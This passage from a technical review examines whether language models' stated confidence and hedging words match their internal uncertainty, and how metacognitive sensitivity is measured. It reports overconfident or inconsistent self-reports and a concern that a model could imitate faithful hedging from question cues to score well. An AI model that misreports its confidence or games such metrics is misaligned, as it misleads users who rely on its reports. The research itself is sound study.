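| Request to report final-layer probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Praise, criticism and a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the probabilities. Asking the models to report the probabilities themselves made no significant difference to stated confidence or to that link. Asking for a confidence score had little effect on the probabilities. Without this request, accuracy was unchanged and the base models' average option probability rose only slightly, from 0.57 or 0.60, depending on the prompt, to 0.62.

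The researchers mainly attribute the weak correlations to models using too few different scores. A model that writes "9" after nearly every answer cannot convey which answers it is less sure of. In a regression over 363 combinations of task, model and prompt, a wider spread of stated scores went with a higher correlation, but also with a larger distance between the signals. Comparisons between versions fit this pattern. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard deviation of the 8-billion-parameter base model's scores rose from 1.16 to 1.32, and the average correlation for those versions rose from 0.057 to 0.126. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation for the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 1.23 to 0.71, and the correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218.

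A correlation can survive a narrow range, as model A shows, but the narrow range makes it more vulnerable to rounding and noise. When model A's statements are rounded to whole numbers out of ten, they become two 9s and three 10s, and its correlation drops from 1 to 0.87. Random variation of half a point would then hide most of the remaining relationship. Internal confidence can also fall in a narrow range, since option probabilities in larger instruction-tuned models are often close to 1. Zhang and colleagues' regression does not establish that narrow scores cause the weak association, because they did not manipulate the spread directly. Their trials with example scores come closer to testing this. Two worked examples with identical scores made the models' own scores less varied and gave lower correlations than two with neighboring scores, such as 5 and 6.

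### A preregistered study

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) fixed their hypotheses and pass rules before running the main experiment. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six tiers of questions: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure ones, deliberately hard factual questions, school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics. They gave each model 500 questions from each tier.

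The internal signal was a probe that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted whether ten sampled answers would vary in meaning more than typical for that pairing. Across the pooled test questions, the Spearman correlation between stated confidence and the probe's output was 0.086. This correlation was not one of the five registered hypotheses.

After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals separately for each pairing, the pooled correlation was 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between pairings. Recalibration pulls both signals toward a pairing's accuracy, so both are low where a model mostly fails and high where it mostly succeeds. The 0.83 is therefore no better a guide to single answers than Zhang and colleagues' 0.483.

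One registered hypothesis was that different ways of asking for confidence would give similar rankings, with correlations of at least 0.60. The measured correlations were far lower. Scores from 0 to 100 correlated at 0.126 with a choice among five labels and at −0.069 with a choice between answering and passing. The two choices correlated with each other at 0.247.

In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ exceeds two thirds. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 cases but passed in 26.8% of those, even though answering with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.7 points on average. Either the stated confidence did not reflect the confidence behind the decision, or these small models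 did not apply the scoring rule.

The study also contains a real counterpart to model B. On 842 questions where every signal was available, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for sampling agreement. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, but it was only half as good as sampling agreement at separating likely successes from unlikely ones.

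### Why the estimates differ

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares two forms of stated confidence on the same multiple-choice questions. Four models, running without step-by-step reasoning, rated their confidence in their answers on a scale of ten labels and, in a separate request, from 0 to 100.

| Study | Stated confidence | Internal confidence | Correlation |
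|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | six labels | option probability | −0.14 to 0.47 |
| Ni and colleagues | "certain" or "uncertain" | token probability | 0.13 to 0.38; 0.12 to 0.95 in bins |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0 to 10 | option probability | 0.135 on average; 0.483 between averages |
| Ghosh and colleagues | scores and labels | probe for varied answers | 0.086; 0.83 after recalibration |
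| Kumaran | ten labels, or 0 to 100 | rescaled option probability | −0.11 to 0.51 |

The largest jumps in the table come from averaging or recalibrating by group. For single questions, the correlation depends heavily on the response scale. For Qwen3 235B on factual questions, Kumaran found a correlation of 0.24 with the labels and 0.51 with the numbers. For Gemma 3 27B on exam questions, the correlation was higher with the labels (0.17) than with the numbers (−0.11). On those exam questions, 292 of Gemma 4 31B's 296 valid numerical ratings were 100, which left almost no variation to correlate.

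The choice of internal measure also matters. The probe of Ghosh and colleagues uses the question alone to predict how much future answers will vary, while option probability concerns the answer already chosen. There is less reason to expect stated confidence in one answer to track the probe than to track option probability. Kim and Kang showed that the text before an answer can reorder token scores, so two studies that both report "token probability" may not be measuring the same quantity.

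More capable models seem to show a stronger association. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had correlations between 0.33 and 0.51 in the studies by Kumar and colleagues and by Kumaran, above the average for the smaller open models that Zhang and colleagues tested. These correlations are still loose, and they do not imply good calibration. On exam questions, GPT-4o's stated numerical scores had a correlation of 0.39 with its option probabilities, but an ECE of 0.504, since it was right only 32% of the time. The option probabilities had an ECE of 0.046, but Kumaran had first rescaled them using separate questions and had not rescaled the stated scores.

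### Testing models that hide their probabilities

Access to token probabilities would help less than it seems for models that reason before answering. The reasoning has often settled the choice by the time such a model writes "B", so the probability of that letter reveals little about earlier uncertainty. In Kumaran's tests of Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on, the option probability had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56 for correctness. *Oops, Wait* (2026) instead uses the whole reasoning text, comparing the probabilities of words associated with correct and incorrect solutions. It reports strong positive correlations between this measure and stated confidence in every model tested. The two signals may share a cause, because a model that has written "wait" several times can draw on that text when it states its confidence.

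Measuring the calibration of stated confidence requires only the model's text and the right answers, so most of the 2026 evidence on leading models covers this kind of agreement. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

These results vary greatly with the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90 to 100% confidence in 123 of its answers in the easier condition. Its confidence in those answers averaged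 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct.

These models' confidence scores still fall within narrow ranges. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of the models on judging the age of a text's author. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged 67.7, with a standard deviation of 7.0, and its correlation with correctness was 0.12. Average confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 across the six models, so a score was a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was correct. Pooling such models would repeat the mistake of treating a correlation between averages as if it applied to single answers.

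None of these four studies compares stated confidence with an internal signal. When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers usually measure how often its sampled answers agree instead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) drew ten answers from Claude Opus 4.7 to each of 48 graduate-level science questions. Agreement averaged 94%, but the most common answer was right only 58% of the time. If the model had stated confidence equal to its average agreement, it would have been overconfident by 36 percentage points.

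Estimating agreement from so few samples can hide a real association. Suppose a model's true agreement rates center on 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and its statements match them perfectly. Using ten samples per question adds a typical error of about 0.13 to each rate, which lowers the expected correlation from 1 to about 0.84. More samples reduce this loss, but *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes that they require generating substantially more text, especially when every answer includes reasoning.

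An easier test is to keep the answer fixed and ask about confidence again in equivalent words. When Meyer and colleagues did this with two models, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers, which would change whether a program using that cutoff accepted them. The test by Ghosh and colleagues, in which a model chooses whether to answer or pass, also works through an ordinary chat interface. These tests can show that a model's stated confidence is unstable or inconsistent with its choices, but a model could do well on both by repeating the same wrong number and acting on it.

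## Whether hedging words match a model's internal uncertainty

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked a model for a number or a label, which chatbot users rarely do. In an ordinary answer, doubt shows only in words such as "I think" or "probably", and an answer without these words sounds certain. To test whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence, researchers first have to measure how certain a sentence sounds.

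### Scoring a single answer

Yona and colleagues' method has four steps. In the first, another language model, called the judge, splits the answer into assertions. For example, the answer "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was born in 1961" contains two assertions.

Next, the judge compares each assertion $A$ with the assertions $A_i$ from $k$ new answers to the same question. The model's confidence in $A$ is its sampling agreement:

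$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. The two-way test used for semantic entropy would treat "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" as different answers. Yona and colleagues consider that test too strict for models that often add detail.

In the third step, the judge rates each assertion's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, as the probability a reader would give it from the response alone. Finally, the researcher computes the faithfulness of a response $R$ with $n$ assertions:

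$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A \in R} |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

Suppose 6 of 10 new samples do not contradict "He was born in 1961", so the model's confidence is 0.6. If the model states the claim without a hedge, the sentence has a decisiveness of 1.0 and a faithfulness of 1 − |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the model adds a hedge and the judge rates the sentence's decisiveness at 0.7, its faithfulness is 0.9. The score penalizes too much hedging as heavily as too little, so a claim that the model always repeats also scores 0.6 if it is hedged to a decisiveness of 0.6.

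Averaging over assertions can hide a mismatch in one of them. If a response makes nine claims whose wording matches the model's internal confidence and then states the birth year without hedging, it still scores 0.96.

### Averaging over levels of confidence

The simplest score for a whole model is its mean faithfulness over many questions, but this depends heavily on the model's confidence. For a model that never hedges, faithfulness equals confidence. Two such models with average confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 would have those same values as their mean scores, although neither conveys any uncertainty.

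Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results with equal weight. This approximates

$$\text{cMFG} = \int_0^1 E[\text{faithfulness} \mid \text{conf} = c]\,dc$$

A model that is always decisive has a faithfulness of $1 - |1 - c| = c$ at confidence $c$. Its cMFG is then

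$$\int_0^1 c\,dc = \frac{1}{2}$$

A perfectly faithful model scores 1, and one that sounds sure exactly when it is unsure, and the reverse, scores well below 0.5.

A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can have a cMFG above 0.5, although papers that use the score often give 0.5 as the value for any such model. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the average gap is $(d^2 + (1-d)^2)/2$. A model that is always decisive would therefore score 0.5, one that put "probably" before every answer ($d = 0.7$) would score 0.71, and one that always said "the odds are about even" would score 0.75. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. This is correct if the model picks either 0 or 1 at random, but levels spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score 0.67.

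A low cMFG can be equally misleading. Suppose a model's decisiveness is always 0.8 plus a fifth of its confidence, the rule that model A followed in the previous section. Its hedges would rank its answers perfectly by confidence, but its cMFG would be only 0.60. Because cMFG measures how close decisiveness is to confidence, it should be reported with a correlation. The unconditional mean faithfulness also helps to detect a model that uses the same hedge for every answer. If a model's confidence averages 0.9 and never falls below 0.5, saying "about even" every time would give a mean faithfulness of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for never hedging.

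### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini. They used PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, and left out ambiguous questions. These are the lowest and highest cMFG scores among the five models:

| Instruction | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
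| Answer the question | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Be only as specific as your knowledge allows | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with worked examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the plain instruction, the models never hedged, so their scores follow almost entirely from arithmetic. The scores are slightly above 0.5 partly because 20 samples give confidence values in steps of 0.05. If those values are evenly spread, unhedged answers score about 0.52.

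Gemini Ultra got the highest score, 0.70, on PopQA when the prompt asked it to hedge. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered its score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's score on the same questions from 0.58 to 0.63. Putting "probably" before every answer would score 0.71, so the 0.70 does not show that Gemini Ultra hedged in the right places. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers even though they were consistent, and failed to hedge some when they were inconsistent.

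Asking models to hedge also changed some of their answers. One model said Harold Pinter wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, but when asked to hedge, it said the writer was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. Refusals, which are excluded from the scores, rose from 1% to 10% of questions.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues found much the same with three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models scored 0.52 to 0.53 with a plain prompt and 0.55 to 0.60 when asked to hedge. Special prompts, such as those in *MetaFaith* (2025), and fine-tuning can raise the score, which reached as high as 0.79 in Eikema and colleagues' experiments.

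*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) puts current leading models' scores at 0.5 to 0.7, without a breakdown by model or prompt. The range is the same as in 2024, and a model that always used the same hedge could score anywhere in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) also describes faithful expression as a challenge for frontier models, and adds that the usual metrics do not penalize a model for repeating the same hedge.

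In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored, step by step, the long working that reasoning models write before they answer. For each of up to 20 steps, they kept the preceding text fixed, sampled ten continuations and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They also used two measures that need no resampling, one based on the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens and the other on token probabilities combined with hidden states.

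| Internal measure | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness, by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of resampled steps | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Token probabilities and hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Five most likely tokens | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The first two columns of scores are not comparable with the earlier cMFG figures. Reasoning models' confidence often falls in a narrow range, which leaves some of the ten bins empty. If empty bins count as zero, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 gets a cMFG of 0.4. Gani and colleagues therefore average only over the range that a model uses. This fixes the problem but changes the baseline. A model that gives one flat claim per answer, with confidence spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0, now scores 0.80 instead of 0.50.

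Gani and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained further on reasoning texts. On graduate-level questions, the further-trained version wrote more self-questioning and correction, and average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46. But the confidence measure based on the five most likely tokens rose from 0.74 to 0.79.

### What "probably" means

The faithfulness score assumes that a hedge has a meaning that readers share. The usual evidence is the 123-person survey that Tian and colleagues used to turn phrases into probabilities. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, list the medians and the range covering the middle half of responses:

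| Phrase | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |
| Improbable | 0.10 | 0.05–0.22 |

If 6 of 10 samples support the birth year and the model says "probably", the answer's faithfulness is 1.00 for a reader who takes the word to mean 0.60 and 0.85 for one who takes it to mean 0.75. Studies also use different scales. Eikema and colleagues, drawing on a review of psychological research, assign "likely" to confidence between 0.55 and 0.70. A model that follows this scale and says "likely" at 0.56 confidence would seem overconfident to the median person in the survey.

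According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the survey also covers only 18 hedging phrases, too few to represent natural conversation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a distribution of confidence values instead of a single number. It collects those values from sentences whose truth nobody can check, so knowledge of the facts cannot influence them.

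Differences in how readers interpret hedges do not explain the low scores of 2024. Readers may differ by 0.15 in the probability they assign to "probably", but if a model gives an unhedged answer with an internal confidence of 0.6, a reader who takes the answer as certain overestimates that confidence by 0.4. How readers interpret hedges matters more once a model starts using them.

A model could also use hedges in its own way, such as saying "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9. Anyone who learned this pattern could then infer the model's confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's sampling agreement over the sentences containing it, then used this average to predict the agreement for new sentences with the same hedge.

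Within a dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Across datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error across datasets was only 0.12, but its hedges all had nearly the same average confidence, which makes predictions easy and means its choice of hedge conveys little.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order on different datasets, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan treated as a separate category. Without them, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For the first two models, the presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice of hedge.

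### Whether the judge reads as people do

Yona and colleagues inserted phrases from the survey into 100 answers and had Gemini Ultra rate the answers. Its average ratings generally agreed with the survey. They also labeled 100 examples for contradictions themselves, and the resulting confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's. Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and its decisiveness ratings for 100 short answers had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their own.

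Judges agree less with human ratings on longer and more varied texts. When Liu and Cohan compared eight judges with average human ratings of 800 texts, the best had a correlation of 0.68, and GPT-5's rank correlation was 0.53. Gani and colleagues found a similar drop with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.88 on short hedged answers to 0.63 on longer texts. They also used this judge to score reasoning, which is more like the longer texts than the short answers, so those scores may be less reliable.

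The judge's instructions may be part of the problem. Decisiveness is defined in terms of the probability that a claim is true, but Gani and colleagues prompt the judge to rate how assertive a statement is. These can differ, because a scientist can write cautiously about a claim and still think it is probably true. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a statement that certain losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution is rated 0.267, while the median person in the survey put "likely" at 0.70.

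A strong judge might also recognize a false answer and rate it as less decisive, although the definition excludes outside knowledge. Checks that only vary the hedge would not detect this. One could test for it by giving the judge two versions of the same sentence, one with the correct name and one with a false name.

### What agreement between samples leaves out

Yona and colleagues (2026) defend repeated sampling by defining hedges in terms of the model's behavior. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it would probably give a conflicting one. They argue that this is achievable in principle, because the model only has to match its words to its own state, not determine which of its beliefs are true.

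They present this as an alternative to refusing. They simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence, an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. Reducing wrong answers to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the highest they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and having models hedge the rest. If a calibrated model has 0.6 confidence in each of 100 answers, refusing them all would discard 60 right answers, while hedging would keep them and still warn the user about the other 40.

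This example assumes the model is calibrated, which faithfulness does not guarantee. Decisiveness concerns whether a claim is true, while confidence concerns whether the model repeats it, so the two should be equal only if the model's samples agree as often as they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed far more often than they were right, so the model would have had to sound almost certain to be faithful.

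The 2026 paper calls such confident errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. Yona and colleagues gave a reason for accepting them in 2024. A model trained on conspiracy theories may be confident of a falsehood, and it would misrepresent its own state if it hedged in line with its accuracy. This is a good reason to use faithfulness when studying whether models report their states honestly, but the calibrated hedge would be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe the claim.

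The best-guess policy that Wagner and Abend describe creates the opposite problem, because an accurate "I'm 70% sure" then counts as too much hedging. Yona and colleagues point out that their formula would work with other internal measures, including ones based on hidden states. Gani and colleagues found that the correlation between decisiveness and confidence ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 for the same steps, depending on the internal measure used.

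### Hedges about the world

Some hedges describe uncertainty in the world rather than in the model's knowledge. Suppose a model with access to a forecast says "It will probably rain tomorrow" in all 20 samples. No sample contradicts another, so its measured confidence is 1.0. If "probably" is rated 0.7, the answer scores only 0.7. But if the chance of rain is 70%, the model has described it correctly.

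Yona and colleagues largely avoid this by testing questions with one settled answer. But one of their examples of a hedged answer begins "As of my last update" and then gives the year Mexico last reached the World Cup quarter-finals. That phrase means the fact may have changed since training, which is different from doubt about the year itself.

Ambiguous questions need another kind of hedge. A model asked when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out could say which release date it means. A model unsure when the first airline meal was served might say "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908". Researchers usually call uncertainty from ambiguity or chance aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, though the 2024 paper reverses the labels. Sampled answers may disagree in both cases, so a model cannot choose the right hedge from agreement alone. The 2026 paper concludes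 that models must also identify why they are uncertain, because the user needs to clarify the question if it is ambiguous but consult another source if the model lacks the knowledge.

The same paper warns that a model could learn to imitate faithful hedging by using cues in the question, such as a rare name. The model's sampled answers tend to disagree about obscure people, so this habit could earn a good score on PopQA even if the model's internal confidence had no effect on its wording.

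## How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Someone with twenty answers from a model and time to check only five needs to know which five are most likely to be wrong. Stated confidence helps if it tends to be lower for wrong answers, whether or not it matches the model's internal confidence. Psychologists have long measured how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

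### Performance, sensitivity and bias

Psychologists distinguish between doing a task, which they call type 1 performance, and judging how well one did it, which they call type 2 performance or metacognition. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from metacognitive bias, which is a general tendency to report high or low confidence. They imagine a person who gets 60% of a set of general knowledge questions right, giving 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her confidence is much too high, but it separates her right and wrong answers perfectly.

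AUROC measures sensitivity. Suppose a model gives its four right answers confidences of 90, 90, 80 and 70, and its three wrong answers 90, 70 and 60. Each pair of a right and a wrong answer scores 1 if the right one has the higher confidence and 0.5 for a tie:

| Right answer | Against wrong 90 | Against wrong 70 | Against wrong 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
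| 80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The total is 8.5 out of 12, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) describes insensitivity to bias as a key advantage of AUROC over a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy.

AUROC is named for the area under a curve. For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. A cutoff of 90 keeps two of the four right answers and one of the three wrong ones, and a cutoff of 70 keeps all the right answers and two wrong ones. The area under the curve is again 0.71. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that machine learning papers often use AUROC to measure how well a score separates two kinds of input, such as spam and ordinary mail, rather than right and wrong answers.

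AUROC is unstable when there are few wrong answers. If the wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90 had been at 60 instead, AUROC would have been 0.96. This instability matters for *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), which tested several GPT models on 108 forced-choice trials each. AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 has no score because of a ceiling effect, since AUROC cannot be computed without some wrong answers.

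### Signal detection theory

AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task. Someone who guesses blindly between two options is right about half the time and has no evidence to distinguish the lucky guesses from the wrong ones. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect more skill at the task instead of better monitoring.

Signal detection theory offers a way to correct for this. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory treats each sentence as producing a single number, the evidence that it is positive. This number varies from sentence to sentence, following one normal distribution for negative sentences and another, centered higher but equally wide, for positive ones. The model answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds some criterion. The sensitivity of the task itself, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two centers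 in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution. If $H$ is 0.773 and $F$ is 0.227, then $d' = z(H) - z(F) = 0.75 - (-0.75) = 1.5$.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the criterion, since mistakes are most common close to it. Given $d'$ and the criterion, we can use the theory to calculate how well such an observer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-$d'$ reverses this calculation by starting from the observed confidence ratings and finding the $d'$ at which an ideal observer would have produced them.

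If the model with a $d'$ of 1.5 has a meta-$d'$ of 0.9, the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is 0.6. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency and interpret it as the share of the available evidence that reaches the confidence ratings. With finely graded ratings and no bias toward either answer, an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.5 would get 77% of the sentences right and have an AUROC of about 0.73. This model's ratings would have an AUROC of only about 0.65, the same as an ideal observer that gets 67% of the sentences right.

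### Where the ratio breaks down

The calculation requires two fixed categories, normal distributions of equal width and roughly constant difficulty. It also requires the confidence rating to draw on the same evidence as the answer, but researchers usually attribute human confidence to a separate evaluation of that evidence, according to Steyvers and Peters (2025) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

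A free-form question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't ask for a choice between two categories. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the categories doesn't work, because $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio stays near 1 however good the monitoring is (Cacioli, 2026, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*). In Cacioli's data, the remaining differences in this ratio between models almost perfectly followed the relative spread of confidence in right and wrong answers. Four-option questions do involve a choice, but a wrong answer can be any of three options, so the evidence doesn't lie along one line between two categories.

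Varying difficulty is a problem even with two categories. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) illustrates this with an extreme case. Half the trials show an image so clear that everyone answers correctly, and the other half show nothing, so people guess and are right half the time. A person who reports high confidence for the clear images and low confidence for the blank ones has an AUROC of 0.83, even though they can't tell which of their guesses were right.

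The effect also appears in real data. Rahnev and Fleming reanalyzed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Including all the contrast levels, instead of only each person's most frequent one, raised AUROC by 0.034 and the ratio by 0.178 but did not significantly change $d'$. Test sets for language models usually mix trivial and very hard questions, so the inflation could be much larger there.

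Other measures from psychology have similar weaknesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of them on human data and found that many depend strongly on task performance. Most also apply only to two-choice tasks.

### Counting information instead

Information theory provides a measure that works for any kind of question. It asks how much confidence reduces one's uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The version Cacioli uses, adapted from work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, is

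$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H(\text{correct})$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct before seeing the stated confidence, and $I$ is the amount by which confidence reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it removes all the uncertainty.

In the example with clear and blank images, 75% of answers are right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.81 bits. High-confidence answers are always right and leave no uncertainty, while low-confidence answers are right half the time and leave 1 bit. Half of the answers have low confidence, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. Knowing the stated confidence therefore removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the original uncertainty.

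That 38% comes entirely from differences in difficulty, so the measure does not solve the problem Rahnev and Fleming describe. It also ignores direction, so a model that was always less confident when it was right would score as well as one that was always more confident when it was right. In a small sample, even random ratings seem to carry some information. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the ratings 2,000 times and subtracting the average score of the shuffled ratings.

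### Token probabilities in four small models

Cacioli applied this measure to token probability, not stated confidence, so the results show how much an internal signal reveals about correctness. Four models answered 5,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. At a temperature of 1, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information share, TriviaQA | Information share, Natural Questions |
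|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 48% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 56% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 58% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 63% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The share varied twofold on TriviaQA, and accuracy did not reliably predict it. Gemma-2 had the lowest share on TriviaQA and Mistral the lowest on Natural Questions, although the paper's abstract lists Gemma-2 as lowest on both. Within TriviaQA, science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but changed the share by less than 0.03 for every model except the Llama base model.

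These differences affect how much a system gains by withholding doubtful answers. If it keeps only the half of its answers with the highest token probability, accuracy rises from 48% to 74% for the Llama base model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2. Llama gained more, as Cacioli emphasizes, but Gemma-2 had less room to improve, and its kept answers were still more accurate. Llama achieved about 55% of its largest possible gain and Gemma-2 about 47%.

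Such scores depend heavily on marking answers correctly, as the paper's history shows. In earlier versions, Cacioli reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic marking had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it missed correct answers inside longer sentences. Better marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from most informative to third most informative on TriviaQA. Cacioli withdrew the earlier claim and replaced the meta-$d'$ ratios from an earlier version. Liu and colleagues still rely on those ratios in their survey when they say that meta-$d'$ ratios rank models in the opposite order to AUROC. The new marking is still imperfect, since people judged 18% of the answers it rejected to be correct.

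Steyvers and Peters write that token probabilities consistently separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. But in Kim and Kang's experiments, which of the two did better depended on the text before the scored answer.

### Stated ratings on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, chose tasks that suit signal detection theory. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They stated their confidence in each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

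| Task | Model | $d'$ | Meta-$d'$ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
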